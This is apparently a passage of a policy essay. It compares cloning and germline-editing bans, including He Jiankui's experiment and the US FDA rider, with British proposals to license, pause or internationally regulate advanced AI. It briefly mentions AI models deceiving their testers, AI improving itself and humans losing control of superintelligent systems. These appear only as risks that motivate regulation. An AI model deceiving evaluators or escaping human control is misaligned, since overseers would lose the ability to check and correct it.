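A healthy embryo must also survive pregnancy, and the closest evidence about that comes from monkeys. In January 2018 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai announced the birth of two cloned long-tailed macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. The researchers treated the eggs with chemicals that help to switch on genes that a body cell normally keeps off. They made the two clones from the cells of an aborted monkey foetus, and needed 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to get them. When they transferred 181 embryos made from the cells of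 adult monkeys to 42 surrogates, two infants were born and both died within days.

The Shanghai scientists have improved on this. In 2019 they reported five clones of one gene-edited macaque, from 325 embryos and 65 surrogates. In 2024 they described a cloned rhesus monkey that had stayed healthy for more than two years. The placenta often fails in cloned pregnancies, so they replaced the cells that would form it with cells from an ordinary IVF embryo. They transferred 11 such embryos and got one surviving animal.

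A doctor who repeated the 2018 results in people would need dozens of women to carry pregnancies, most of whom would miscarry, and might end up with a child who died in the first week. No competent clinic would try this even if it were legal. Difficulty and danger explain nearly all of the absence of cloned children up to about 2018, and much of it since. These obstacles are getting weaker, though. Companies now routinely clone pet dogs for about $50,000 each, and a Korean group that includes Hwang Woo-suk, who faked the stem cell results of 2004 and 2005, has reported cloning more than a thousand dogs.

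### Weak demand

Pet cloning shows that some people will pay a lot for a genetic copy. But given the other ways to have a child, few people would want to clone one except bereaved parents and those who want a copy of themselves. *WIRED*'s 2001 article featured a rich father who wanted to clone his dead son, and its writer predicted, "Where there is a demand, there will probably be a supply."

He underestimated how much demand it takes to develop such a technique. IVF improved because thousands of couples paid for it every year, even when it usually failed. A few grieving millionaires can pay for an attempt at cloning, but they cannot support a field of medicine. Because demand was weak, nobody lobbied to repeal the bans either. Patients and families campaigned for mitochondrial donation in Britain and Australia, but reproductive cloning has never had a comparable group.

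### Careers and money

Karpf stresses two obstacles that have little to do with criminal law. One is professional discipline. *WIRED* had published a story in which university biologists secretly clone a girl, and Karpf points out that they would have had to lie to their ethics board and falsify annual reports for years. Everyone on the team could expect to be fired, and the junior members would never find another post. This helps to explain why the people who promised clones were outsiders, since the scientists who had the skill also had careers to lose.

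His other obstacle is money. Breakthroughs need years of basic research, which governments mostly fund. Venture capitalists tend to avoid it because nobody can estimate the odds of success. In 1997, President Clinton barred the use of federal funds for cloning people, and other governments took similar steps.

The funding argument is the weaker of the two. Governments refused to pay for human cloning but paid for much of the science it would need. The New Atlantis cites more than three dozen American federal grants between 1991 and 2004 for cloning-related work on monkeys and other primates, and the monkeys in Shanghai came from a state institute. The funding limits also did not stop the Oregon team from succeeding with human embryos. Nobody funded the last stage, from embryo to birth, and investors had little reason to when there were so few customers. Karpf is right that predictions of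 inevitable human cloning failed, but he goes too far when he calls it "still the realm of science fiction". The early steps work, and few people able to continue have wanted to.

These explanations also depend on one another. Deaths among cloned animals made legislators willing to pass bans, and the bans made it easier for universities and investors to refuse to support cloning. No one can therefore say precisely how much each explanation contributed. But if every ban had been repealed in 2005, there would almost certainly still have been no cloned child by 2015. The effect of repealing the bans today is much less certain.

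### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A third such child was born to another couple the following year.

He Jiankui's method was ordinary IVF with one extra step. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. An embryologist injected each egg with a sperm and with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, aimed at the gene *CCR5*, whose protein most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The team then tested a few cells from each embryo and transferred some of the edited ones. By his account, it took 11 embryos in six attempts to start the twin pregnancy, far fewer than the 79 embryos the Shanghai team used to produce two cloned monkeys. Scientists had produced healthy gene-edited monkeys by 2014, four years before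 the twins were born.

The experiment had almost no medical purpose. Clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing the sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural *CCR5* variant that protects some people, and one twin apparently still had a working copy of the gene. He Jiankui called the three children "healthy, beautiful babies" in a January interview, but nobody independent has evaluated them, according to Zimmer (2026) in the New York Times.

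Since 2003, China's health ministry had prohibited clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, and national guidelines on stem cell research had prohibited transferring research embryos to a womb. These administrative rules had no criminal penalties of their own and relied on hospitals and ethics committees to notice violations. According to the court that later tried him, He Jiankui's team forged an ethics approval. They also sent other men to give blood in place of the fathers, who had HIV and were therefore barred from IVF. Some of the doctors involved did not know that the embryos had been edited.

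Professional discipline failed too. He Jiankui did much of what Karpf considered unrealistic. He deceived reviewers, and members of his team helped him despite the risk to their careers. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some urged him to stop, but none alerted the authorities or the public. He seems to have expected praise, since he had hired a publicist and recorded videos for the announcement. A clear criminal ban might have changed that expectation or deterred his colleagues, though someone willing to forge documents might have gone ahead anyway.

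In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. No Chinese crime covered editing a child's genes, so the court convicted him of the general offence of practising medicine without a licence.

In March 2021, China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The maximum sentence is three years in serious cases and seven in especially serious ones. A scandal over gene editing therefore led China to add cloning to its criminal code as well. He Jiankui left prison in 2022. Stein (2025), reporting for the American public broadcaster NPR, wrote that he had gone "from repentant to defiant" and was vowing to resume the work.

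### Better tools and new companies

CRISPR in its original form cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. When Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University tried this on human embryos in 2020, to correct a gene that causes blindness, the repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the whole chromosome. In June 2026 the same group reported on base editing, which nicks one strand and changes a single DNA letter. According to Zimmer, the researchers changed two genes, sometimes both in one embryo, and found none of the extensive damage seen in 2020.

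But some embryos became mosaics, with the edit in some cells but not others. A clinic can safely test only a few cells from an embryo, so it might miss this. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, objected that screening ordinary IVF embryos makes much more sense than a new method that "we can never truly de-risk".

Companies had begun to form before these results. In August 2025 Manhattan Genomics became the first to announce publicly that it would try to produce gene-edited babies, and its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". Tie had briefly been married to He Jiankui, but said he had nothing to do with the company. The company closed after about four months of operation because the founders fell out, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, ran out of money in late 2025.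 A third, Preventive, has $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, in New York in March 2026. In its launch announcement, the company promised to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board, on severe inherited diseases. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that by September the company was testing its technology on cells in the laboratory and hoped to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. No company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

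### Who wants edited children

If editing were used only to prevent disease, demand would be nearly as weak as for cloning. Embryo testing already works for most couples who carry a genetic disease, so editing would help only those whose embryos would all inherit it. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year could come from such couples. Numbers are higher elsewhere. India may have up to 200 couples certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

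Some enthusiasts draw the opposite conclusion from these figures. Max Berry, a founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that curing disease offered "not really any benefit", and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies or something similar. The meeting's organiser, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, told Undark that he expects AI to destroy the world and hopes a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing it.

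It is doubtful that anyone can supply this, because hundreds or thousands of genes each influence intelligence very slightly, and Egli thinks the limit is perhaps three to five edits per embryo. But one of the genes he edited affects the risk of heart disease, and parents might still pay to lower that risk. Companies can also sell enhancements before they are able to deliver them. Demand for edited children could therefore become much larger than demand for clones ever was, and unlike cloning, editing already has some public support. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But majorities in 16 of those countries also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so the support may not be very solid.

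### Calls for a pause

In 2019, after the twins' birth, a group of scientists including two CRISPR pioneers called for a worldwide moratorium on edited babies, perhaps for five years. Governments did not adopt one. In May 2025, three bodies representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year ban. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* describes this as significant because the bodies speak for major biotechnology firms. These firms also have a commercial reason to support a ban, since they sell treatments for patients already born and a scandal over edited babies could hurt their business.

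The three bodies estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. Berry told his audience that someone with enough money could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. A ban matters most in the period between these two estimates, when someone could implant edited embryos before researchers understand the risks.

In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for enforceable international rules, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). No such rules are close to adoption, and governments are still working out their own positions. South Africa's research ethics council published guidelines in 2024 with a section on heritable editing, then withdrew that section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates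 objected. The council is now consulting on a replacement, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

### The American rule against trials

The United States blocks edited babies through a rider, a clause in its annual spending law. A company that wants to test an unapproved medical product on people must first apply to the FDA for an exemption from the ban on such products. Normally the trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money acknowledging any application for research in which scientists deliberately create a human embryo with a heritable genetic change, or edit one to introduce such a change. Under the rider, the application also counts as never received, so the 30 days never start and no trial can lawfully begin. The fiscal year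 2026 text is in section 734 of the agriculture and FDA spending act (U.S. Congress, 2026).

The rider also prevents American clinics from offering mitochondrial donation, for which Britain made a special exception. But it does not stop privately funded scientists from editing embryos in the laboratory, as an article in Jewish World Review explains.

It also expires unless Congress renews it every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it after four years, and the full committee restored it two weeks later with support from both parties (Center for Genetics and Society, *What Rider?*). The committee's chair, Nita Lowey, objected that the rider was a blanket refusal that ignored the merits of each case (Roll Call, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research in ag bill*, 2019). Sanford Bishop, who had removed it, came to see it as a safeguard until other committees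 could write a proper law, which they have not done. In June 2026 the House passed a spending bill for fiscal year 2027 that repeats the rider (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026).

Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line" and bought time for discussion. That seems right for companies operating openly in the United States. They need investors, insurance and eventually paying patients, all of which are hard to get for an illegal trial. It is less clear that the rider is why the two start-ups failed. Bootstrap Bio could not find enough investors. The legal risk may have been one reason, but its founder did not say so.

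### Law when a technology gets easier

Cloning bans have had an easy test, because few people have had both the skill and a reason to break them. Rules against germline editing faced a harder test, because anyone with a good IVF laboratory and a knowledge of CRISPR could attempt it. Ministry rules did not stop He Jiankui, the first person determined to try, and his experiment produced three children who may pass their edits to their own children.

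Law can still limit the use of a technology once it is feasible. No further gene-edited children are known to have been born since 2019, although the tools have improved and He Jiankui published enough of his method for others to copy it. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples. The health ministry called it premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. Prison sentences, new criminal laws and the American rider probably all helped deter others, along with the scientific risks and the prospect of being disgraced as He Jiankui was.

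As demand grows, companies have more reason to move abroad or lobby to change a ban. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Undark, and Bootstrap Bio's founder talked of running trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. A national ban does not apply to clinics in these places unless it also covers what citizens do abroad, and the resulting children can come home. Manhattan Genomics said it was lobbying to revise the rider, and companies with good results in embryos will be able to bring patients to help argue for changing the law.

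Cloning has faced hardly any pressure of the second kind, so its bans have lasted with little effort. The ban on editing has weaker foundations. Much of the opposition to editing concerns safety, and Robin Lovell-Badge, who helped to organise all three international summits on editing, says the technology is "definitely getting there". If the safety objection weakens, legislators will have to decide whether they have other reasons for the ban that they are prepared to defend against parents who want to use the technology.

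## The Warnock committee as a model for regulating AI

People who want Britain to regulate AI as it regulated embryology mostly point to the Warnock committee and the HFEA, and say little about the cloning ban. Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* (Princeton University Press, 2024) makes their case most fully. Harding advised Nick Clegg when he was deputy prime minister and later worked for the AI company DeepMind.

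### Verity Harding's argument

Harding looks for lessons for AI in the earlier technologies of space travel, IVF and the internet. She argues that the disputes over IVF in the 1970s and 1980s resembled many of today's disputes over AI, and that Warnock answered them with clear moral lines and a practical way to regulate. Harding thinks this did not hold the science back, because once researchers and investors knew what the law allowed, they could commit to work that the public would tolerate. Britain gained a strong life sciences industry and some 400,000 IVF babies as a result.

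The industry's growth under regulation is, on its own, poor evidence for Harding's claim. About 6,000 people had fertility treatment in 1991, when the HFEA began work, and more than 52,000 did in 2023, according to a Commons speech in Westminster Brief's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Regulation)*. But IVF also grew enormously in the United States, which has no equivalent of the HFEA.

Her argument is stronger if one asks what would have happened in Britain without a regulator. In 1985 the Commons backed a ban on experiments on IVF embryos, and the promise of strict licensing later helped to change members' minds. Similarly, British patients can have mitochondrial donation because Parliament trusted the HFEA to approve each case, while Congress stops American regulators from considering it. Regulation helped embryology because the likely alternative was a ban. British AI companies do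 not currently face a ban, so they have less reason than the embryologists had to ask for a regulator.

ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, likewise argues that much of the innovation people hope for cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate and evaluate AI. This is plausible in medicine, where doctors need a reason to trust a product, but less obviously true of chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people adopted without waiting for a regulator.

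Reviewers disagreed about how far Harding's history applies to AI. William Hague, a former foreign secretary, said her parallels "should make policymakers think". Aylett, in *How history suggests AI might be regulated*, found the book useful but politically blind. Williams was unconvinced by the examples in his *Book Review* for Exeter Cathedral. He doubted that one country's experience of IVF was a good guide to regulating a global industry, and worried about how long Britain had taken to regulate IVF.

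### What peers asked for in January 2026

On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords debated how to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer, said that Britain had handled a similar problem "brilliantly" in the Warnock report (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She said the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, was doing good scientific work but was studying what the models do, not what they should do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to work out a moral framework and then a legal one. She asked whether the government would consider something like Warnock's inquiry.

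Lord Leong, who replied for the government, did not address the request, though he promised to write to peers whose questions he had not reached. He said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, in practice by the existing regulators of medicine, finance and so on. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. Leong answered that the government was still finding out at which level to regulate. He personally thought that a single AI bill would be very difficult, "because we may miss something".

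Baroness Harding tried again on 26 January, this time asking for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, replied by pointing to the AI Security Institute and said its approach was "bearing great fruit". Her reply did not address the question, because the institute can find out that a model can deceive its testers but has no mandate to decide whether anybody should be allowed to build such a model.

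Three days later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who as a health minister had taken the 2001 cloning bill through the Lords, opened a debate of his own on superintelligence. He praised Warnock for thinking through the moral question before the technology existed. Lord Tarassenko supported a commission but thought a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable. According to Westminster Brief, Clement-Jones recalled that the Lords' committee on AI had recommended Warnock's approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed it.

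In February, Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* called on Britain to lead the world towards a pause. He wrote that the country had regulated powerful technologies "before they fully materialised", and gave IVF standards in the 1990s as his example. The example is wrong as it stands, because Louise Brown, the first baby born through IVF, was already thirteen when the 1990 Act came into force. The 14-day limit, which he had used in the debate, is a much better example.

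A bigger difficulty with citing IVF in support of a moratorium is that Britain never paused IVF. Clinics kept treating patients and scientists kept studying embryos while the committee sat and Parliament debated. The history supports letting work continue under licence. The cloning ban is a closer precedent for what Hunt wants, but his article does not mention it.

### A committee led by an outsider

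Warnock was a philosopher and many of her committee's members came from outside medicine and science, so the committee was hard to dismiss as a profession writing its own rules. AI needs outsiders at least as much as embryology did, because many of the people who best understand the most capable models work for the companies that sell them. Tarassenko suggested that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, could help run the commission. He wanted the commission to hear from experts who disagree about how close superintelligence is, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks it may be near, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is a long way off.

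A commission would probably not settle the matter, though. The Warnock committee itself split over embryo research, and the Commons voted for a ban seven months after its report, so Baroness Harding was too generous when she told the Lords that Warnock had settled public opinion. The committee gave Parliament a detailed proposal that supporters could defend for six years until they won.

Regulators of AI may not have six years. The 1990 Act came twelve years after the first IVF birth, and AI is changing much faster than IVF did. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that this "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months, mainly on software tasks. It was about an hour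 in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

The rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. If the trend continued for two years, as long as Warnock's committee sat, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work. Nobody knows whether it will, but a commission that started by studying the models of 2026 would risk reporting on systems that hardly anyone still used.

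Supporters of an inquiry can reply that the government caused most of the twelve-year delay, by waiting four years to appoint the committee and taking another six to pass a law. An inquiry can also move faster now. Britain's commission on AI in healthcare was still new when Our Health Partnership's *Between Innovation and Integrity* (2025) described it in October 2025. It published its recommendations the following September, in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). By 6 October the government had accepted all 44 of them, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). But that commission dealt with one sector, which already had a medicines and devices regulator to carry out its advice.

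Parliament can act even faster. Hunt's cloning bill took thirteen days from introduction to royal assent. But it was a narrow ban that almost everybody supported, whereas people ask for a Warnock-style inquiry when they do not yet agree.

The law also has to keep up with new developments after Parliament passes it. Sarah Devaney, a professor of healthcare law who chaired the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' working group on the 14-day limit, told a meeting in Parliament in May 2026 that amendments had kept the 1990 Act up to date with the science. *PSC Disc Meeting 18th May 2026* (Science in Parliament, 2026) reports that she still listed embryo models and laboratory-grown eggs and sperm as challenges. The Act's one major overhaul came after eighteen years. An AI regulator would need wider powers to change its own rules, so Parliament would have to delegate decisions that it kept for itself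 in embryology.

### A line that people can understand

Checking compliance with the 14-day limit only requires counting days, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives on 8 January, complained that governments, companies and researchers use "artificial general intelligence" to mean different things. Tarassenko offered the Lords a scale from a Google DeepMind paper, ranging from systems comparable to an unskilled person to systems that outperform every human. Parliament could ban systems at the top level, but someone would still have to test whether a particular model had reached it.

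A figure like METR's would be easier to write into a statute. But ErnestScribbler also found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. With that much uncertainty, a 14-day limit could fall anywhere from day 6 to day 32. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the problem may get worse.

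Another option is to limit the amount of computation used to train a model, which a company can count. Like the 14-day limit, this would be only an indirect measure, in this case of what the model can do. But human embryos develop at much the same rate as they did in 1984, while programmers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. A limit that was strict when Parliament set it could therefore become lax within a few years.

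The 14-day limit also did not restrict scientists at first, because they could not keep embryos alive that long in the laboratory. Once they could, they began asking for a longer limit. Sceptics can reasonably say that Britain has never shown it will keep such a limit when people badly want to exceed it.

Hunt and Baroness Harding see acting early as the whole advantage, because a limit is easier to agree on before anyone depends on crossing it, and superintelligence does not exist yet. But AI companies already depend on the prospect of building it. In 1984 no company had raised money on the promise of growing embryos to day 15, whereas Hunt told the Lords that AI companies had made superintelligence their explicit goal. A ban would reduce what investors will pay for those companies long before it stopped any experiments, so lobbying against it would start at once.

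Some developers might accept a limit that also bound their rivals. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. That condition would be hard to meet, but his statement suggests that he objects mainly to pausing alone.

### A regulator that grants licences

The HFEA controls embryo research before it happens, and few proposals for AI go that far. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called in September for an AI bill and a new regulator, because no single body co-ordinates the existing ones. It also called on Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate the rest according to risk. The new regulator would be concerned mainly with how people use AI. The proposals of ControlAI, a campaign group that supported Hunt's debate,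 are closer to the HFEA model. According to Clement-Jones, they include licences for advanced AI and a duty to demonstrate safety before deployment.

An AI law copied from the 1990 Act would make it a crime to train a model above some threshold without a licence. Each developer would have to name a person responsible for the work. Inspectors could enter the premises and read the records, and a committee could suspend the licence if the inspectors found something worrying. The law would also list a few things that no licence could permit.

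Britain has a partial substitute in the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models by January 2026. Developers co-operate with it voluntarily, much as embryologists did with the Voluntary Licensing Authority before 1991. Unlike that authority, which decided on applications, the institute does not approve anything. Tarassenko wanted the government to consult on giving the institute a statutory basis and requiring companies to open their models for testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, similarly concluded from the history of other regulated industries that voluntary schemes are no substitute for a regulator with enforcement powers.

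Far fewer companies can train the most capable models than the hundred or so fertility clinics in Britain, and they need enormous data centres full of scarce chips. This weakens the common objection to the comparison, that fertility clinics are few and easy to find. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park told the Lords on 8 January that the data centres and chips gave governments a means of control. But another peer argued in Hunt's debate that superintelligence would take far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be much easier to hide. Goldsmith is probably right about today's largest training projects, though cheaper methods could make the other peer right later.

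Copying is a more serious problem than hiding, because a trained model, unlike an embryo, can be sent electronically. Once a developer publishes a model, or a thief steals one, anyone with enough computers can run and alter it, and no licence committee can recall it. Even the HFEA struggles with businesses that don't need premises, since it licenses clinics but not online fertility services. BioNews' *MP aims to bring online fertility services under HFEA* reports that an MP proposed to close this gap after one such provider collapsed.

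The inspectors would also have less evidence to judge by. An HFEA inspector can check whether an embryo is still in the incubator on day 15. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A licensing body could respond by refusing every application until a developer had such proof. A strict version of the HFEA might therefore have the same effect on the most powerful systems as Hunt's moratorium for some time.

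### A national rule that others adopt

Many countries, including Australia, adopted the 14-day limit. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker said Warnock's committee had followers "the world over", but added that a country that goes first also risks falling behind, as Britain had with its railways (Parallel Parliament). Governments gave up little by copying the limit, because none expected to gain much money or any military advantage from older embryos. They expect both from AI. The peer who thought superintelligence would be easy to hide said his greatest fear was that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first while the West held back.

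If only one country acts, that fear is a stronger argument against a moratorium than against licensing, because licensing would let most work continue. But British licensing would not cover most AI development, which happens in other countries. Leong told the Lords that American companies were the main providers of the most capable models. A British licence would cover Google DeepMind's laboratories in London and any data centre in Britain, but not a company training a model in California or China.

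The government could require foreign developers to get a licence before they sell to British customers. This would give it some influence over them, though a company might decide that the British market was too small to justify applying. Licensing sales would not reduce the danger that most concerns Hunt, which is that somebody in another country loses control of a superintelligent system. That would put Britain at risk even if no British customer had ever bought access to it. Embryology never raised this problem, because although British law cannot stop a foreign doctor from cloning a child, the child would be no threat to people in Britain.

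Britain would also not be first this time. Clement-Jones listed the European Union, South Korea, Singapore and China as already ahead of it in regulating AI. Britain's best chance of being copied may be in technical standards, because a government might adopt a British test for AI even if it would never adopt a British statute. The AI Security Institute co-ordinates an international network on testing AI, whose ten members include the United States and the EU.

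### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He proposed an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", to be the centrepiece of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four parts:

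- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These rest on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Anyone can understand that principle, so it is something like Warnock's 14-day limit on embryo research, but it does not specify a number. The plan does not include the kind of commission Baroness Harding wanted, and nothing in the announcement would require developers to ask permission before building a more powerful model.

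Burnham's plan also reverses the order followed in embryology, where Britain passed its own law and other countries borrowed from it. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which has no timetable. Ten days earlier, the government had answered the Joint Committee on Human Rights by stressing the role of existing regulators. There is a good case for seeking international agreement first, because most developers are abroad. But the record in embryology is discouraging, since national statutes have lasted for decades while the attempt at a United Nations treaty on cloning produced only a non-binding declaration.

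Agreement may be no easier to reach through the G20. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that in September G20 members, including Britain, backed an American position favouring existing regulators over new ones for AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement that same month. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles.

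*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) notes that Burnham will host the summit in Manchester in November 2027. If METR's trend holds until then, the length of tasks AI can complete will have grown about tenfold. Burnham conceded to the MPs that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the summit.

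## Cloning bans as evidence that advanced AI could be prohibited

Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence often hear that nobody can stop a technology once scientists know how to build it. Some of them answer with cloning. Their argument runs like this:

1. In the late 1990s, well-informed people said that human cloning was inevitable.
2. Governments and scientists refused it anyway.
3. More than 25 years later, there is still no known cloned child.
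4. Advanced AI may look inevitable now, but societies could refuse it too.

People called human cloning inevitable, and so far they have been wrong. It is unclear how much the bans contributed, because cloning a person was also difficult, dangerous and of interest to very few customers. How much this weakens the argument that advanced AI could be prohibited depends on who is making it.

### Who makes the argument

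Karpf draws the most modest conclusion. He thinks calling a technology inevitable is a way to avoid arguing for it. In 1998, Richard Seed, the physicist who promised to clone a person, thought nobody could stop science. Andy Grove, who led the chipmaker Intel, said that year: "Technological change and its effects are inevitable. Stopping them is not an option." In Karpf's view, the case for cloning people was weak, so enthusiasts discussed when it would happen instead of whether it should. He saw Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, doing the same by repeatedly promising that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) was nearly certain, and that someone else would build it if OpenAI did not. Karpf wanted Altman to explain why anybody should want AGI.

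Karpf needs only one failed prediction to show that confident experts can be wrong about what is inevitable, but one failure doesn't show that they usually are. People who called the spread of the internet inevitable, for example, were right. Also, not every cloning enthusiast avoided arguing the merits. In 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, defended cloning in *WIRED* with the weak argument that fear of clones was "just another form of racism".

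Anthony Aguirre is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), he lists human cloning, human germline engineering, eugenics and advanced biological weapons as technologies that humanity either chose not to develop or stopped advancing. He wants governments to likewise prevent the development of AI significantly more capable than the best systems of early 2024, by putting hard limits on the computation that developers may use.

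Of the four examples on Aguirre's list, only cloning fits the description well. Three gene-edited children have been born. Several governments sterilised people for decades as part of eugenics programmes before abandoning them. The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning them. Cloning, the best example, is also the one that hardly anybody wanted. However, the list takes up only one sentence of a long essay, and most of Aguirre's case concerns the dangers of AI.

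*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, gives many examples of restraint but does not include cloning. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust". Treaties ended the weather warfare of the Vietnam era. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

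Maas thinks people underestimate how often governments give up technologies, because they remember the weapons that were built and mostly forget the ones that weren't. When a government drops a technology for moral or safety reasons, observers later tend to assume that it would never have worked. People who say that cloning failed because it was hard could be making this mistake. But the difficulty was real in this case, since scientists who tried to get stem cells from cloned human embryos failed for years in laboratories where the work was legal.

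Maas is also cautious about AI. He says restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea, and he finds these conditions weak or missing for AI. Reproductive cloning met two of them, since it offered nothing profitable before the first birth and most people found it repellent.

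### Whether anyone was tempted

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would fall on others. This criterion excludes technologies that nobody stood to profit from, because their absence doesn't show whether people can resist a technology they want. It also excludes technologies that a developer dropped to protect itself.

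Reproductive cloning mostly fails the test because it had too few likely customers to support a business, and a skilled embryologist who tried it would probably have lost their job. Severino Antinori and others who announced clones were clearly tempted, but they said they had gone ahead rather than resisted, and there is no sign that they had the skill to succeed.

Cloning for research best fits the criterion of a resisted temptation in the history of cloning. Australia banned it in 2002, largely for the sake of the embryos, even though scientists expected it to lead to new treatments. Parliament lifted the ban four years later. Some American states kept their bans, but scientists soon learned to make similar stem cells from skin, which left much less temptation to resist.

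Germline editing is a fairer test than cloning a child, and it is becoming fairer. Investors have funded start-ups, some parents would pay for healthier or cleverer children, and American law blocks trials mainly to protect the people who would be born. He Jiankui used germline editing to create babies in 2018. No more edited children are known to have been born since 2019. That shows restraint, but only for about seven years, and the companies cannot yet deliver what would make the most money.

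AI Impacts found larger temptations elsewhere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger:

- Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
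- Many countries have blocked nuclear power stations or made them very expensive, in some cases at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers could have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner. Nobody ran such a trial until several vaccines already had approval.

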